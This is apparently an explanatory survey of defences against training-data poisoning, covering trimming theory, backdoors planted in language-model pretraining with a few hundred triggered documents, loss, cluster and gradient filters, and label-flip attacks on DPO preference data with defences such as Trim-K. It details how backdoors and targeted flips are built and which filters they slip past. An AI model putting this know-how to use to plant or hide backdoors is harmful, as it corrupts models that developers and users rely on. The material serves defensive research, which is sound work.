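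This changes when the clean data have heavy tails (very large values are rare but not negligible) and the defender caps all values at a threshold τ. Lowering τ discards more signal from the clean extremes, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−β), while raising it lets each poisoned value distort the result more, which causes a total error proportional to ρτ^γ. For example, β is 2 if the share of clean values above u falls as u⁻³, and γ is 1 if the attacker places the poison at the threshold. With ρ = 1% and all constants set to 1, the two errors are as follows.

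| Threshold τ | Lost signal (τ⁻²) | Influence of poison (ρτ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.020 | 0.270 |
| 4.64 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.093 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.200 | 0.203 |

The errors are equal when τ = ρ^(−1/(β+γ)), which is 4.64 here. Each is then ρ^(β/(β+γ)). Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the excess risk is of order

ρ^(2β/(β+γ))

With β = 2 and γ = 1, this is ρ^(4/3), or 0.0022 at ρ = 1%. The smooth case gives ρ² = 0.0001, so the harm is more than 20 times as large, ignoring constants. Cleaning the data also helps less, because reducing ρ to a tenth reduces the harm by a factor of 22 instead of 100. With lighter tails, β is larger and the exponent approaches 2.

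The formula also shows how much a wrong guess about ρ increases the error. A defender who expects 8% poison when there is only 1% sets the threshold half as high as it should be. This halves the influence of the poison but quadruples the lost signal, so the total error rises from 0.093 to 0.209. Trimming MNIST too heavily had a similar effect.

### When there is little clean data to outweigh the poison

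The exponent also depends on how many examples there are for each parameter. Halder and colleagues solve a regression model in which each example gives information about only one parameter. If each parameter has many examples, the clean ones dilute the poison, so the poison shifts every parameter by about ρτ and adds (ρτ)² to the risk. If each parameter has only a few, a single poisoned example can shift its parameter by about τ. The share of parameters affected is proportional to ρ, so the average squared error is of order ρτ², which is much larger than (ρτ)².

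With the same tails as before, the best threshold gives an excess risk of order ρ^(4/3) when data are ample and ρ^(3/5) when they are scarce. At ρ = 1%, ρ^(3/5) is 0.063, about 29 times ρ^(4/3). Simulations matched the predicted exponents for a range of tails. With extremely heavy tails, the exponent is instead smaller when data are ample.

When data are scarce, the harm is also uneven, with most parameters unaffected and a few badly wrong. The result suggests that rare cases are vulnerable in two ways, because a strict threshold removes their signal and a loose one lets a single poisoned example outweigh them. However, the theory does not model groups of people or classes of images.

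### Tests on language models

The theory grew out of experiments with pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages, into which they inserted artificial chats. In these chats, the user's message contained an unusual character repeated ten times, and the reply was either random characters or French text translated from an English document.

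For each value of ρ, they compared the poisoned model with a clean one of the same design, trained on the same number of tokens. They measured perplexity (e raised to the average loss) on clean text. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed Cρᵃ, with a non-integer exponent a. Both C and a changed during training.

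At the planned end of training, both were larger for bigger models. Some of this may be due to longer training, since the largest model's listed budget is 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the paper's rule gives for its size.

Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts as a threshold in these runs, although no one applied one. Gradient descent learns quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and much more slowly in nearly flat ones. Stopping training therefore leaves some of the clean signal unlearned, but continuing gives the poison more time to act in the flat directions. This explanation requires a heavy tail of nearly flat directions, which they found in a model with 168 million parameters.

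The exact results hold only for the simplified regression model. Applying them to language models requires several untested assumptions, including that training ended near the point where the lost signal and the poison balance. Halder and colleagues therefore present the mechanism as plausible but not established. They also used more poison than studies of targeted attacks do, and the scarce-data result suggests that the measured exponent may not hold at much smaller ρ.

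## Do these methods work for language models and preference data?

A language model is pretrained, then fine-tuned into an assistant, first on sample questions and answers and then on people's preferences between answers. An attacker may be able to poison the data at any of these stages, but most tests of trimming, neighbour filters and noise used small images with one label each.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

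Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Larger models were trained on more clean text, generally about 20 tokens per parameter. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100.

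A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The largest model read 260 billion tokens, which makes ρ = 0.00016%, measured in tokens. For the smallest, with 12 billion tokens, ρ = 0.0035%. The same attack therefore worked at values of ρ that differ by a factor of 22, both far below the 1% common in attacks on CIFAR-10. (General quality on clean text does depend on ρ, as Halder and colleagues found.)

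A method that discards a fixed share of the data becomes more wasteful as datasets grow. If a developer discards 1% of the 260 billion tokens, they lose about 6,200 clean tokens for every poisoned one, even if they remove all the poison. If the method ranks documents no better than chance, 247 or 248 of the 250 poisoned ones remain, and the developer would have to discard 60% of the data to get down to 100. In practice, a developer can hardly set the kept fraction α just below the true clean share of 99.99984%, so almost everything that trimming removes will be clean.

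Certifying a model against 250 added documents is also hard. Partition aggregation would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 separately trained models. With differential privacy, 250 changes can multiply the expected error by e^(250ε), and ε must be 0.004 to keep that factor at 2.72.

Adding clean data does not solve the problem either. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Further training on only clean data weakened a pretraining backdoor, but slowly. In a limited test, later fine-tuning removed their pretraining backdoors, though they consider it an open question whether it would do so in realistic training.

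### Filtering text by loss

A language model has a loss on every document, so trimming can in principle be applied to text. But ITLM restarts training in each round, and repeating pretraining several times would take an enormous amount of compute. No published work appears to test ITLM on poisoned pretraining data. Measuring the loss once with an existing model, and discarding documents with a high perplexity, takes less compute.

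This would probably catch the gibberish documents. If the random tokens are drawn uniformly from about 200,000, even a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly cannot predict them, so its loss on them stays near ln 200,000 ≈ 12.2. However, Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Its training documents continue in German after the trigger, and a model trained on enough German should predict most of that text easily.

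*Winter Soldier* (2025) tested two filters on poisoned pretraining text, with no attempt to disguise the poison. A quality classifier rated all of the poisoned text as low quality. The poisoned text's perplexity under a Llama model averaged 8.6 and was never below 6.2. To remove all of it by perplexity, a developer would have to discard everything above about 6, which probably includes a lot of ordinary web text.

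Losing that text could make the model worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared training on 670 million tokens of web text with training on five filtered versions of it. With enough passes over the data, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. The filters were not designed to find poison, and 670 million tokens is very little for pretraining, so the result may not hold when text is plentiful.

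Trimming by loss failed in a direct test on fine-tuning. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught it to refuse questions on a chosen topic. Dropping the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, so the poisoned fraction ρ rose slightly, to 1.04%. The paper suggests that the poison was easy to fit because the model had already learned to refuse requests during safety training. Trimming has the same problem with image backdoors that a network learns first.

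### Neighbours and clusters in feature space

The deep k-NN filter takes a vote among the labels of an example's nearest neighbours. This can work for text classifiers, but a generated answer has no comparable label, because two good answers to similar questions may share few words. Nobody appears to have tested the filter on poisoned pretraining text or on fine-tuning data for generated answers. The closest tests are of methods that look for clusters or outliers.

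In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets with a poisoning rate of ρ = 10%. Without a defence, four backdoors succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. They never succeeded after filtering with CUBE, which clusters examples by their feature vectors. On the WebQA dataset, CUBE flagged all the poisoned examples, but it also flagged about two clean examples for every poisoned one, or roughly a fifth of the clean data. Accuracy on WebQA fell by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

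Their own filter, GradSentry, examines the gradient of each example separately. For the model's last layer, this gradient is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of several independent directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes

−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln 16

The result is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to score higher. Zhao, Xu and colleagues say this is because the model has to learn the link between trigger and answer from them as well as the ordinary task. GradSentry found all the poisoned examples in every test, and on WebQA it flagged fewer clean examples than poisoned ones.

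All four attacks added the same misleading sentence to the answers, which may have made the poison easier to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used less conspicuous poison, mixing 100 examples that resembled ordinary mathematics exercises with 5,040 clean ones (ρ = 1.9%). It tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model judge, and most configurations found none of the poison.

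### Noise

Noise can't be added to text as it is to images, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly the way pixel values can. A defender would instead have to add noise to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, or replace some of the words. No published work appears to have tested either approach against poisoned pretraining or fine-tuning text. Paraphrasing, the nearest equivalent to purifying an image, did not stop the poison that Draganov and colleagues studied.

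The only evidence on gradient noise comes from an attack meant to expose private training text rather than plant a backdoor. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) used DP-SGD to train GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, on poisoned data. The attack worked when the noise was weak, and noise strong enough to stop it made the model unusable. The paper argues that DP-SGD limits the influence of each record but not the overall shape of the loss. No one has tested whether gradient noise would stop a backdoor in a language model.

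### Learning from preferences

To make a model's answers more useful, developers ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, each answer has a hidden quality r, and people prefer answer A to B with probability e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a separate reward model to estimate this quality, then trains the language model to produce answers with high estimated quality.

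Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimises the loss −ln p, where

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = β · [ln(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − ln(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x))]

Here π(w|x) is the probability the model gives answer w, and π₀(w|x) is the same probability before preference training. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

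At the start of training, p is 0.5 for every pair. Suppose β = 1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. Then z = ln 4, p = 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. If an annotator or attacker had swapped the two answers, the loss would be 1.61. In preference data, ρ is the share of pairs in the wrong order. At ρ = 50% with random errors, the labels carry no information.

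Early work on filtering poisoned preference data found no reliable method. *RLHFPoison* (2023) considered only basic filtering by loss and called defence a challenging problem. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that detecting poisoned preferences was ineffective, but that attacks weakened when the reward model and the language model were trained on separate data.

### Correcting for random flips

If flips are random and their rate is known, a developer can correct the loss without finding them. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced such a correction, called rDPO:

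[(1 − ρ) · L(w, l) − ρ · L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ρ)

L(w, l) is the DPO loss for the observed order, and L(l, w) is the loss for the reverse order. With ρ = 30%, the pair above has a corrected loss of −0.82 if the observed order is right and 2.65 if it is wrong. The average of these, weighted 70% and 30%, is 0.22, which is the loss on the true order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the denominator reaches zero at ρ = 50%, and says that most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%.

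*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) explains that another variant, cDPO, trains the model towards a chosen level of confidence in each preference. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), is closer to trimming because it gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. At its usual setting, the weight is proportional to e^(−loss), so a pair with a loss of 0.22 counts four times as much as one with a loss of 1.61. Models trained with Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% of pairs correctly without added flips and 58.8% with 40% random flips, where guessing would give 50%. These scores were higher than those for DPO, cDPO or rDPO.

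*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also reduces the weight of suspected flips. It trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, of which 0% to 30% were randomly flipped. At most half of the pairs it flagged were real flips, which is why it reduces their weight instead of reversing them. At every flip rate, judges preferred its answers to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on data without added flips. Since this includes 0%, some of the gain must have another cause, perhaps errors already in the original data.

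### Ranking pairs by the harm they could do

An attacker would choose the most harmful label flips instead of random ones. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) designed a defence against such attacks, Trim-K Robust-DPO, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their theory covers log-linear policies, in which a fixed network turns each prompt and answer into a feature vector ψ, training adjusts a single parameter vector θ, and the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(ψ·θ).

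Let v be the feature vector of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The gradient of the DPO loss is −β(1 − p)v for the right order and βpv for the wrong one. Although p changes during training, the difference between the two gradients is always βv. With β = 1 and p = 0.8, for example, the gradients are −0.2v and 0.8v, and with p = 0.5 they are −0.5v and 0.5v. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, had used this fixed shift to design attacks. Trim-K uses it for defence:

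1. Give each pair the score s = β‖v‖, the size of the shift that flipping it would cause.
2. Remove the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is at least the number of flips the attacker can make.
3. Train on the rest with ordinary DPO.

Trimming by loss uses a model to find bad examples, but those examples may have influenced the model. Trim-K instead ranks pairs before training by how much harm they could do and removes the highest-ranked, without checking whether their order is right. Swapping a pair's two answers only reverses the sign of v, so an attacker who can only flip pairs cannot change the ranking. The most similar regression method is the filter that discards unusual inputs regardless of their outputs.

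The cost is that Trim-K removes the pairs whose answers differ most in feature space, and clean pairs of this kind can have a strong influence on what the model learns. A softer version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps them at a lower weight. The pair with rank r gets the weight

e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)  if r ≤ K, and 1 otherwise

With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the highest-scoring pair has a weight of 0.09, the pair at rank 24,000 has a weight of 0.30, and the weight approaches 1 at the cut-off. A smaller τ brings the method closer to Trim-K, and a larger τ closer to DPO.

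### What the theorem leaves open

The main theorem limits how far the average gradient on the poisoned data can be from that of DPO on clean data. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest scores and t the next highest score. For any set of at most K flips, the gradient error of Trim-K is at most

S/N + Kt/N + Kt/(N − K)

With plain DPO, each flip changes the sum of the gradients by a fixed vector whose length is the pair's score, so K flips change the average by at most S/N. This is also the first term of Trim-K's bound, and the other two terms cannot be negative, so Trim-K's bound is never smaller than plain DPO's. Suppose there are ten pairs, with scores of 2, 1.5 and eight times 1, and K = 2. Plain DPO's error is at most 0.35, while the bound for Trim-K is 0.80.

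The theorem therefore does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Yang, Xu and Lai acknowledge that their guarantee does not rank methods.

Trimming can still help, because the bound overstates the harm of dropping a clean pair. The proof bounds the length of that pair's gradient by its score s, but the actual length is (1 − p)s. Once the model fits the pair with p = 0.8, dropping it removes a gradient of length 0.2s, while flipping it shifts the sum of gradients by s. Trimming therefore replaces large errors with smaller ones if the attacker flips mostly high-scoring pairs, but if the attacker flips others, it removes clean pairs and leaves the flipped ones in the data.

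A second theorem limits the change in the parameters to the gradient error divided by the curvature of the loss, provided training stays within a bounded region. The curvature can be very small, which makes this limit loose. Yang, Xu and Lai therefore also test versions with a penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters. The penalty increases the curvature, but it also limits how much the model can learn from clean data.

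### Results on three preference datasets

The largest test used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), with 384 features from a small text network. Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 30% of the pairs, which they call a severe stress test. The targeted attack chose flips that together push the model towards the mirror image of the clean solution, on the opposite side of the starting point. The table gives the KL divergence from a model trained by DPO on clean data, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means perfect agreement with that model, but the divergence does not measure the quality of the answers.

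| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
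| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. The remaining error of 0.018 comes from the lost data, and is the same when the defender trims 30% of a dataset without any flips. Soft-Trim-K had an error of only 0.007 in that case. (In the "no flips" column, the defender knows there are none and sets K to zero.)

Against the targeted attack, trimming alone was worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with 27,768 clean ones. Trimming with the penalty reduced the divergence to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130, so trimming contributed little. WDPO and KLDPO, two methods designed for changes in the kind of data, did slightly better, at 0.103 and 0.107, but they ended about as far from the clean solution even when no pairs were flipped.

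The penalty looks less effective when judged by the parameters. The attacker's target was 40.3 from the clean solution, and training started halfway between them, about 20.2 from each. After the targeted attack, Trim-K with the penalty ended 21.2 from the clean solution, so by this measure training on the poisoned pairs with the defence was slightly worse than not training at all.

The two methods designed for random errors, rDPO and Dr. DPO, did much worse than plain DPO against both deliberate attacks. rDPO, which was given the true flip rate, had the lowest divergence under random flips, but under the targeted attack its divergence was almost four times that of plain DPO. Its correction cancels errors only if they are random. Dr. DPO had twice the divergence of plain DPO even under random flips. It probably failed against the deliberate attacks because the model fitted the attacker's pairs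 and gave less weight to the clean pairs that contradicted them.

Smaller tests applied the targeted attack to 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets: SHP, HH-RLHF (comparisons of assistant replies) and UltraFeedback. The divergence in these tests covers only the two answers in each pair, so the numbers can't be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty | Soft-Trim-K with penalty |
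|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

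With 30% of pairs flipped, both forms of trimming did worse than plain DPO on every dataset unless they included the penalty. Adding trimming to the penalty improved on the penalty alone by at most 0.004. With 5% flipped, the penalty at least doubled the divergence, so a defender who expects few flips would do better with plain DPO.

Without the penalty, trimming rarely helped even when the defender could choose the best K. In another test, the attacker flipped 20% of pairs, and the defender chose K by comparing each result with a model trained on clean data, which a real defender would not have. In eight of nine runs of Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was K = 0, which means trimming nothing.

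The impact score did matter when flips were deliberate. Yang, Xu and Lai compared Trim-K with a version that removed the same number of pairs at random, using the penalty in both. Removing pairs by score worked better against the targeted attack and when the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs. Random removal worked better with random flips or clean data, where nothing offsets the loss of the most influential pairs.

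### Beyond log-linear policies

Developers usually train many layers of a language model rather than one parameter vector on top of fixed features. The shift from flipping a pair is then β times the difference between the gradients of ln π(w|x) and ln π(l|x). This difference changes as the parameters change, so a ranking computed before training can become outdated. The theorems also no longer apply.

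Yang, Xu and Lai tried a small nonlinear network with 272 parameters on fixed text features, again with 30% targeted flips. The divergence was 0.213 with plain DPO, 0.297 with Trim-K, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with both. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence with both to 0.106, but Trim-K without the penalty was still worse than no defence. Trim-K does not appear to have been tested in training that updates the layers of a language model.
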